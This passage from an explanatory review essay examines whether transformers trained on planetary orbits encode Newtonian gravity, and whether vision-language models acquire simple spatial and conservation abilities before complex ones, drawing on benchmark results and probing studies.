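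same-state score = P(same answer, given the same state)

different-state score = 1 − P(same answer, given different states)

Both scores are needed because a network that gives every input the same answer would do perfectly on the first. Vafa and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. They then compared five designs on the walker task. Four of them, an RNN, an LSTM and two Mamba networks, update a running summary after each move, while the fifth, a transformer, can look back at every earlier move.

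| Design | Same-state score, untrained | Same-state score, trained | Different-state score, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Transformer | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Mamba | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

After training on the same walks, every design always made a legal move its top prediction, but the designs generalised differently on the new tasks. We would expect this if architecture constrains learning.

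For orbits, the researchers created 100 tasks with 100 examples each and compared the network with an "oracle", a simple model given the true state. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

A network that does poorly on this probe may still have learned something about the state from training. On the board game Othello, a trained transformer scored no better than an untrained one on either measure. But when the researchers fine-tuned both to judge which player had more pieces on the board, the trained one was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%.

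### Five formulas for gravity

The researchers also fine-tuned the orbit network to predict gravitational force itself. For our own solar system, they gave it 1% of the true force vectors, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems, and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to see which law its predictions followed. Newton's law is

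F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of predictions, and none resembled Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). Three of the five didn't contain the distance at all. With the oracle's predictions, the search found the correct law every time.

Vafa's team concludes that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network. If its predictions followed no simple formula, the search would probably return a different poor fit for each sample, even if the network processed every system the same way. The result is good evidence that the network did not generalise by Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it uses a different law for each sample.

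The oracle also had an unfair advantage because it received the planet's mass directly. The positions don't reveal this mass, since a light planet and a heavy one follow practically the same orbit around a much heavier sun. The researchers partly made up for this by including two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. The search then returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which at least weakens with distance but still isn't Newton's law.

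### Did fine-tuning erase the force?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) and argue that the test itself damaged what the network had learned. They froze a transformer trained on orbits and fitted a linear probe for the force. On 50 sets of systems outside the training range, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.45 for a probe on the raw input. When they fine-tuned the whole network instead, the correlation was 0.05. Fine-tuning had weakened the network's encoding of speed and distance but left its encoding of mass intact.

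They suggest the fine-tuning data were too narrow. The sun's mass was the same in every example, so the network could reduce its error without keeping everything it had learned about other systems. This is a reasonable objection to the test on our solar system, but it doesn't explain the five formulas, because the systems in that experiment had suns of many different masses.

The two teams also ask different questions. Internò and colleagues show that the network contains information about the force, while Vafa and colleagues test whether the network relies on that information when it learns something new. Both results can be true, but together they rule out the simplest interpretation of the first experiment, which is that a standard transformer encodes nothing about gravity.

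### Seven thousand unrelated bins

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the network's design, beginning with its input format. Each input bin starts as a random vector, as with learned position encodings, so the network has to learn from the data that bins 3,500 and 3,501 are neighbours.

In the network that Vafa's team released, a linear probe on these vectors recovered each coordinate with an R² of about 0.86. The vectors preserved the rough order of the bins but lacked much of the fine detail. When the researchers plotted a circular orbit from the probe's readings, it appeared as four fuzzy clouds.

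To find out what a good map requires, they trained small transformers on one-dimensional sine waves, with between 64 and 1,024 bins. The missing part of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33)

where D is the number of training tokens and V the number of bins. To keep the quality of the map constant, D has to grow in proportion to V^(1.33/1.15), or V^1.16. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires 2^1.16, or about 2.2, times as much data. Going from 128 bins to 7,000 would take about 100 times as much.

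This formula doesn't extend to the orbit network. For 20 billion tokens and 7,000 bins, it gives a 1 − R² of about 0.0000001, but the measured value is 0.14. Liu and colleagues found that improvement slows markedly with very large amounts of data. The probe may also account for part of the advantage of fewer bins. It had 32 weights, and if the researchers fitted it to all 64 bins at once, even random vectors would give an R² of about 0.5.

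They call the poor map a "deal breaker" because a network can't calculate a force without knowing distances. But the R² of 0.86 describes only the input vectors. A network that predicts positions almost perfectly must distinguish nearby bins somehow, perhaps in later layers or in a form that a linear probe can't read. The correlation of 0.91 in the replication also suggests that tokens make the force harder, but still possible, to learn.

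### Why small errors grow

A network can also take coordinates as plain numbers instead of tokens, so it doesn't have to learn that 3.1 is close to 3.2. Vafa's team had tried this and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute the poorer results with plain numbers to errors that accumulate when a network uses its own predictions as input.

Errors can grow quickly under the rolling ball's rule, which predicts the next position as twice the latest position minus the one before it. If the latest position is off by 1 mm, the next prediction is off by 2 mm, the one after by 3 mm, and so on. If every step also adds a new error of 1 mm in the same direction, the total after 50 steps is 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 mm. Tokens provide some protection, because each prediction has to land in one of the bins, so a small enough error disappears.

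The researchers' solution was to add random noise to the past positions during training, while keeping the target exact:

loss = Σ ‖rᵢ₊₁ − f(rᵢ + σεᵢ, …, r₀ + σε₀)‖²

Here rᵢ is the position at step i, f is the network, εᵢ is random noise and σ sets its strength. The network learns to make good predictions from slightly wrong positions, as it must when its own predictions become its input. Without noise, the predicted planets often fell into the sun or flew off. The orbits had average radii of roughly 0.5 to 2, and a σ of 0.1 worked best.

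When the researchers tuned both the noise and the number of bins, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than tokens for every amount of training data they tried. Without noise, tokens could forecast better when there was a lot of data, which probably explains the earlier result. Unlike the input format, noise is part of the training, not the architecture.

### Two positions or a hundred

Even with continuous coordinates and noise, the network didn't encode the force precisely until the researchers also limited how many past positions it could use. They had simplified the task to a single planet orbiting a fixed sun, with the same solar mass in every simulation and 100 positions per orbit.

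Newton's law determines acceleration, which is the change in velocity. A planet's current position and velocity therefore determine its whole future path around a given sun, and its last two positions are enough to estimate both. For short time steps, the rule is the rolling ball's plus a correction for gravity:

next position ≈ 2 × latest position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

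Suppose a planet moves on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where gravity at that distance causes an acceleration of 1. The researchers use a time step of 0.2. If the planet's x coordinate was 0.9801 at the previous step and is now 1, the rolling ball's rule predicts 1.0199 for the next step. Gravity reduces this by 0.2² × 1 = 0.04 to 0.9799, very close to the true value of 0.9801.

The researchers trained transformers with different context lengths, the number of past positions a network can use. They fitted linear probes for the force and its components, and for quantities that describe the ellipse, namely its long and short axes and a vector that points towards the planet's closest approach to the sun.

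| Context length | Force (R²) | Ellipse (R²) | Long forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | more accurate |

Between these two lengths, the force became steadily harder to read and the ellipse easier. These were separate networks, so the comparison doesn't show that any one network switches from ellipses to forces, or back, as it trains.

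The long-context network forecasts better because it can average out errors. In the circular example, gravity shifts the planet by 0.04 per step. If each of the last two positions has a typical random error of 0.01, the rule's prediction is off by about √(2² + 1²) × 0.01 = 0.022, more than half of the shift. An orbit around a known sun has only four unknowns: its size, elongation, orientation and the planet's place on it. Fitting these to the 100 coordinates of 50 positions would reduce the typical error along the observed path to about √(4/100), or a fifth, of the error in a single position.

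Under this explanation, a longer history gives the network a better solution, which a short context rules out. As an inductive bias, the short context therefore makes the network's forecasts worse but its encoding of the force more precise, rather than simply making the network prefer one of two equally good solutions.

### Does a readable force mean a Newtonian network?

The evidence for the two kinds of network comes from linear probes, so it matters how well an untrained network would score. With the sun's mass fixed, the force depends only on the planet's current position, which the network receives directly, so a probe could partly read the force from random layers. In a related experiment with pendulum videos, *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (Bao, 2026) found that readouts from untrained networks correlated with the pendulum's energy at up to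 0.908. Without such a baseline, the R² of 0.9 could mean that the long-context network learned most of the force law or that it learned nothing about it. The difference between 0.9 and 0.999 is still informative, because the probes were the same.

A network may encode the force without using it. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) added errors to a model's predictions of how the state of a simulated pole balanced on a cart changes. Probes could still read the state perfectly, although control of the pole got worse. Intervening on the network would give stronger evidence than probing it. Bao held the energy-like quantity in three trained networks constant while they predicted 50 steps ahead, and the networks' errors fell by about 3%. Holding random quantities constant usually made the errors much larger, although for one of the three networks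 several random choices also reduced them. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, had already proposed criteria for deciding whether a transformer uses a particular method on a simpler system, an oscillating spring. For the orbit network, researchers could change the encoded force and check whether the predicted path bends by the expected amount.

The short-context network can't be following the simple rule above in every case. On the most elongated of the small orbits in the data, a planet passes the sun at a distance of 0.1 and a speed of about 4.2. Moving in a straight line at that speed, it would cover more than eight times that distance in one time step. The force at its latest position is then a poor predictor of its next position, so the network needs a more complicated calculation.

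The name "Keplerian" is also open to question. The orbits in the data take between 11 and 89 steps, so every sequence contains at least one complete revolution. A long-context network could therefore predict partly by copying the previous revolution, without fitting an ellipse. A better test would be to nudge the planet onto a new orbit halfway through the sequence. A network that fits one ellipse to the whole history would then make wrong predictions for a while, and its errors would differ from those of a network that copies the last revolution.

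Recovering a known formula can be equally ambiguous. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports that frequencies encoded by a network trained on simulated orbits follow Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's period to the size of its orbit. The fitted exponent was −1.4991, compared with −1.5 in the law. But the training orbits obey this law, so any network that encodes their frequencies accurately will reproduce it.

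The researchers also knew the answer in advance. They chose a context of two because Newton's law requires two positions, and they knew which quantities to probe for. Someone studying an unknown system would probably choose the context length that gave the best forecasts, which here would make the network less likely to learn the force. Two positions also wouldn't be enough for Vafa's original data, where the suns have different masses. The same two positions could come before a sharp bend around a heavy sun or a slight one around a light sun, and the network would need a third position to tell which.

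Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned the mechanism would perform much better in situations unlike its training data. They could test this with objects that pass the sun once and never return. These obey the same force law but don't follow ellipses, so the short-context network should have an advantage, at least for the first few steps.

### Adding structure without shortening the memory

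Liu (2026) argues in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, an essay on the results, that several world models can be equally good when a network has only one task. He suggests training on more varied motion, including chaotic systems where curve fitting fails. He also suggests restricting only some parts of a transformer to the recent past, because a strict limit would harm tasks that need a long memory.

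In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested other changes while keeping the 7,000 bins and the full history. One change added the planet's angular momentum as an extra training target. Angular momentum depends on the planet's mass, distance and sideways speed, and stays constant throughout an orbit. Another change had the network predict the planet's movement relative to its star instead of its absolute position. A "pairwise" version also included a component that proposes the next movement from the distances and relative motion of the bodies. A further "temporal" target trained the network to predict how its own internal activity changes as the planet moves.

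Each network received 32 positions per body and predicted 128 more. The table gives averages over three training runs, and lower is better in both columns.

| Network | Squared position error (AU²) | Drift in angular momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Angular momentum as extra target | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Relative movement | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Relative movement, temporal target | 0.14 | 0.73 |
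| Pairwise | 0.06 | 0.61 |

The standard network's error varied greatly between runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. In a larger comparison with five runs each, the network with the angular-momentum target beat the standard network every time. It beat a network with an extra target that is not constant along the orbit in only three of the five, so the benefit may not come specifically from conservation.

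The pairwise network made the best forecasts but conserved angular momentum less well than the network with relative movement alone. A network can therefore predict better without learning the physics better, as also happened with context length.

Christou and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks to predict force vectors from 25 examples per orbit. They measured how well the predicted directions matched the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The standard network averaged 0.34, and the network with relative movement and the temporal target averaged 0.54. Even 0.54 is weak, because the force points towards the star and the input includes both bodies' positions. These figures come from a single pre-training run.

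Extra training targets may help because learning some quantities barely improves a network's prediction of the next position. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, describes a network that could have inferred a hidden constant from a sequence but didn't, because doing so would have reduced the prediction loss by only about 0.3%. When training also required the network to predict the constant, the network learned to encode it.

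### What the architecture supplies here

In the conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu's team writes that such a world model is "impossible to learn" without the right inductive biases. That claim is too strong, because a probe could read the force approximately in the replication with tokens and a long context. But the context-length experiment supports the view that architecture constrains what a network learns and training supplies the content. Limiting the context to two positions only prevents the network from using older ones. The limit contains no information about suns, ellipses or inverse squares, and the network learns the rest from the orbits.

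The result also suggests that the data alone do not determine what a network encodes, because networks trained on the same orbits precisely encoded different quantities. By contrast, padding or a causal mask gives a network position codes before training, through the architecture alone.

Changing the law of gravity in the training data would test this interpretation more directly. If a spring pulled the planet towards the sun, the force would grow with distance, but the orbits would still be ellipses, centred on the sun. A network with a context of two should encode the spring's force as precisely as it encoded gravity. If it encoded an inverse-square force instead, more of what the network learns would come from its architecture than anyone has suggested.

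## Do vision-language models acquire simple spatial abilities before complex ones?

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures or video in words. It usually combines a language model with an image encoder, which turns each picture into lists of numbers that the language model can process alongside text. In January 2026, *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced BabyVision, a set of 388 visual puzzles of the kind found in children's books and tests. Adults averaged 94.1% and the best model 49.7%. By July, the best models had nearly caught up with adults. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 90.5% for Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7% for Kimi K3, all using Python code.

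Other simple tasks, such as counting, remain hard. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro vs Kimi K3*, a comparison by the software company Roboflow updated in November 2026, Gemini scored 71.6 on counting and Kimi K3 scored 46.0.

The studies that compare simple spatial abilities with complex ones mostly tested models from 2025 or earlier. The scores are too old to show what current models can do, but they can still indicate whether abilities appeared in the order that theories of child development predict.

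### Small models are not young models

In *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, Luo, Li and Deng (2025) argue that people's complex abilities grow out of simple ones. A child who understands conservation, Piaget's term for the fact that rearranging things doesn't change their quantity, has a basis for learning arithmetic. A child who can work out what another person sees can later work out what that person intends. They accept that many psychologists have given up the idea of sharply separated stages, but think the general order from simple to complex still holds.

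A network that developed in the same way would acquire simple abilities first, and would never master a complex ability while lacking the simple one it depends on. Testing this properly requires checkpoints saved during training, which developers rarely publish for vision-language models. Researchers therefore compare finished models of different sizes, using the smaller ones as substitutes for earlier stages of training.

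But a small model has completed its training too, and it met abstract material alongside simple material from the start. Models of different sizes also often come from different developers, who use different data. BabyVision scores for models from Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, show how little size can reveal:

| Model | Weights (billions) | BabyVision without code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 4 | 14.6 |
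| Qwen3-VL | 8 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 32 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 235 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3.6 | 27 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 | 65.7 |

The first four scores come from Chen and colleagues and the last two from Qwen. Within Qwen3-VL, making the model almost 60 times larger added less than 8 points. Of the two models with 27 billion weights, the newer one scored 37 points higher. Qwen based it on the architecture of an earlier generation, Qwen3.5, so most of this gain probably came from training.

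### Cups, mountains and tools

The broadest comparison of simple and complex abilities is Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*. They wrote 1,503 questions about 12 abilities and tested 230 models. They assigned each ability to one of Piaget's stages:

- **Infancy:** the boundaries of objects, continuity, permanence, spatial layout, and perceptual constancy (knowing that a thing keeps its properties when its appearance changes).
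- **Middle childhood:** intuitive physics, perspective-taking, conservation, and which categories include which.
- **Later childhood and adolescence:** understanding intentions, mechanical reasoning and tool use.

Many questions adapt classic experiments. To test object permanence, a video shows a ball being hidden under one of several cups, which are then shuffled, and the model has to find the ball. The perspective-taking questions include Piaget's three-mountain task, in which a doll looks at a miniature landscape from another side and the child picks the picture that shows the doll's view. Li and colleagues repeated every question with the answer options in different positions, so that a model could not gain by favouring one position.

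The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two simpler and two more complex abilities.

| | Permanence | Perspective-taking | Intentions | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.1 | 92.0 | 82.0 | 91.9 |
| o1 | 57.0 | 55.2 | 87.5 | 98.2 |
| GPT-4o | 52.9 | 43.1 | 85.2 | 96.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 43.4 | 28.9 | 80.5 | 98.0 |
| InternVL3-78B | 74.1 | 73.8 | 34.7 | 91.6 |
| QVQ-72B | 53.2 | 83.3 | 30.7 | 94.8 |

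GPT-4o matches people on questions about intentions and tools but does much worse on questions about hidden objects and other viewpoints. Li and colleagues found this pattern in most models they tested and call it a core knowledge deficit.

The scores don't follow the developmental order very closely, though. Averaged over each stage, GPT-4o trails people by 13 points on the abilities of infancy, 29 on those of middle childhood and less than one on the last group, so its weakest abilities are in the middle. Seven of the 30 models the paper lists scores for are better at perspective-taking than at understanding intentions.

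The assignment of questions to developmental stages is also open to dispute. Spelke includes the representation of agents among the core systems present in early infancy, and toddlers can use a spoon. If some of the questions about intentions and tools test early abilities, GPT-4o's results would no longer suggest that it has complex skills without simple ones. It may just be bad at tasks that depend on exact positions.

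Li and colleagues also checked whether complex abilities depend on simple ones. If tool use depends on permanence, for example, models that are good at one should tend to be good at the other. Scores for permanence, continuity and spatial layout correlated only weakly with most of the later abilities. But they did predict results on most public benchmarks, some of which require complex reasoning, so the evidence is mixed. Even a strong correlation wouldn't have proved dependence, because better training data can raise all the scores together.

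The effect of size was estimated by fitting a straight line to accuracy against the number of weights. For seven of the nine simpler abilities, accuracy rose significantly less with size than it did for the complex ones, and for perspective-taking it fell. One suggested explanation is that larger models more often answer from the camera's viewpoint instead of the other person's. Young children make a similar mistake but grow out of it, so if larger models do make it more often, the change with model size is the opposite of the change with age in children.

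### The same question with the opposite answer

Models can reach a right answer through a shortcut. To check for this, Li and colleagues took 45 questions and changed the pictures so that the same wording had the opposite answer. One original picture shows a bridge that seems to narrow in the distance although its width is constant. A matching picture would show a bridge that actually narrows. A model that judges by appearance gets only the second right, while a model that has only learned that bridges have a constant width gets only the first right.

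Some models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals and worse than chance on the altered versions. Others showed the opposite pattern. Most were above chance on both, but almost none matched people in doing equally well on both. With 45 pairs, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so a small difference between a single model's two scores could be sampling error.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, used the same idea on a larger scale to study conservation. They made 192 videos in which something changes its appearance but not its quantity:

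- **Number:** a row of coins changes its spacing.
- **Length:** one of two straws moves.
- **Size:** a piece of playdough changes shape.
- **Volume:** liquid moves to a glass of a different shape.

Each video has a matched control in which the quantity changes. The models received 3 to 16 frames and chose either "same" or one of two differences, such as more coins in the upper row or more in the lower row. The researchers tested 112 models. Six people answered a sample of the questions with 98% accuracy.

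A model that always answers "same" gets every conserving video right and every control wrong, for an average of 50%. The models averaged between about 20% and 69%, and most were slightly above 33%, the score for guessing. Most models got 40–80% of the conserving videos right but only 10–40% of the controls. Models that did better on one kind of video tended to do worse on the other, with a correlation of −0.51.

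Counting only pairs in which a model got both videos right removes the benefit of always giving the same answer. On this measure, 82 of the 112 models scored below 10%. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025, scored above 33%, which Luo and colleagues treat as chance. But a model guessing at random would get one video right 33% of the time and both right only about 11% of the time (⅓ × ⅓), so other models may have beaten chance too. The 82 models did worse than guessing because always giving the same answer fails every pair.

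These errors are systematic, but they differ from a young child's. A child who doesn't yet understand conservation typically thinks a row of coins contains more when it is more spread out, and so fails on the conserving videos. The models tend to give the older child's answer, "same", whether or not it is true. Without the controls, many of them would have appeared to understand conservation.

The preference for "same" doesn't come from the videos. When Luo and colleagues replaced the frames with blank white images for 62 of the models, between 71% and 86% of answers were "same", depending on how they grouped the questions. With text alone, the share was between 68% and 74%. With the real videos, the models answered "same" only about 60% of the time when it was correct. The videos changed the models' answers but didn't make them reliable.

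Scores on the conserving videos were almost unrelated to model size (R² = 0.02), but larger models tended to score higher on the controls (R² = 0.24). The larger models were probably a little better at detecting real changes. Luo and colleagues think that they merely lean more towards saying that something changed, but that alone should have lowered their scores on the conserving videos.

Giving the models more frames did not reliably improve their performance. Asking them to reason step by step made their answers about number and length worse. Defining conservation in the prompt didn't help either. Cosmos Reason, a model with extra training on physical common sense, failed in much the same way.

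The researchers also looked inside one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When it wrongly answered "same", it was more confident than when it correctly reported a change, and it paid more attention to the first frame. The model may therefore be relying on the initial state without updating it. The researchers haven't yet altered the attention to see whether the answers change.

### Models and three-year-olds

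BabyVision compares models with children directly. Its puzzles include following one line through a tangle, finding an object's shadow and counting the blocks in a pile when some are hidden. Chen and colleagues gave 20 of the puzzles to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12 at a single school. Each age group had 20 children, who were given 45 minutes to finish.

Most models at the time scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 points below the six-year-olds, a difference of four answers on the 20-question test. It scored 49.7% on the full set, so models that now score about 90% with code would probably outscore the six-year-olds.

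The early results were uneven. The best score was 20.5% on counting blocks, where adults made no mistakes, and 70% on continuing a pattern of rotations, which seems more abstract. Chen and colleagues suggest that models do better when they can put the rule into words. The puzzles come from children's materials but aren't arranged in the order that children develop the abilities, so they can't show whether the simplest abilities come first.

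Some of the progress since January may be specific to such puzzles. Chen and colleagues published the test and collected 1,400 similar puzzles for training. Training on puzzles like these could raise a model's score without improving other abilities, such as counting in ordinary photographs. The difference between Kimi K3's results on BabyVision and on Roboflow's counting test would fit this explanation, but it could also come from the use of code.

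### Missing knowledge or missing detail?

Luo, Li and Deng think that models lack core knowledge and that their complex skills are unreliable as a result. They consider three possible reasons for the lack:

1. **No innate faculties.** The brain may have specialised systems for objects, number and space that the models' architecture doesn't include.
2. **Knowledge that is hard to retrieve.** Nearly every picture illustrates perceptual constancy, but few texts state it. A model may have learned the principle in such a scattered form that it can't apply it when needed.
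3. **No groundwork.** Children learn about simple things first, while models get simple and abstract material together.

They argue that the first reason doesn't make the problem unsolvable. Even if core knowledge is innate in people, other learners may be able to acquire it from data, and language models can already use symbols, which infants can't. The second reason has some support. In the tests by Li and colleagues, naming and explaining the relevant concept in the prompt raised accuracy by about 6 points. The third has less support, because the experiments with video from children's head cameras found little or no benefit from training in age order.

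They propose training models on more data about simple concepts. A physics simulator could, for instance, generate endless versions of the three-mountain task with different landscapes and positions for the doll. A year later, the same three researchers and their colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the conservation tests. They now think that further training is unlikely to fix the problem and that models probably need a different architecture that tracks an object's state over time. The evidence for this is thin. They tested only one model with extra physical training, and the two Qwen models of equal size show how much scores on simple visual puzzles can rise with little change in architecture.

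Chen and colleagues instead blame a loss of visual detail. A person compares two shapes directly, but a model has to compress them into a form its language part can use, which may erase small differences in a curve. A model that follows a tangled line by describing it in steps can easily switch to the wrong line at a crossing. Qwen3.8's score rose from 65.7% to 85.6% with code. This supports their explanation if the model used the code to enlarge or measure parts of the picture, but code also helps with counting and calculation.

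Models may also have learned many of their answers from text. Descriptions of conservation experiments usually conclude that the amount stays the same, which could explain the responses to blank images. When Luo and colleagues added written captions to the videos, the models still favoured "same" for number and length but switched to favouring a change for volume and size. Reliance on text is compatible with a loss of detail, since a model that can't detect the difference may give the answer that is usual in texts.

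Finally, the test format could make models look less or more capable than they are. The conservation questions ask whether two quantities are the same, so a model that tends to say "yes" would seem to understand conservation. Chen and colleagues suspected that answering in words puts models at a disadvantage, so they had image generators draw answers to 280 of the puzzles. The best generator solved only 18.3% and never traced a correct path through a maze. But the generators were different models from the ones that answered in words, so the result doesn't show whether drawing would help those models.

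The four explanations predict different results in tests that researchers could run on current models:

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing core knowledge | Train one copy of a model on simulated permanence and perspective tasks, and another on the same number of unrelated scenes | Only the first copy becomes more reliable at complex tasks that neither has practised |
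| Lost visual detail | Fit a probe to the image encoder's output for matched conserving and control videos | The probe can't tell them apart |
| Answers learned from text | Use events that texts usually describe as a change, such as ice left in the sun, and show blank images | The usual answer switches from "same" to "changed" |
| Test format | Ask whether the quantities are different instead of whether they are the same | "Yes" is still the most common answer |

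Even these tests wouldn't show which ability a model acquires first. For that, researchers would need checkpoints from a single model and matched pairs of questions for every ability. Without the pairs, a model that answers "same" to every question early in training would seem to have acquired conservation before counting.
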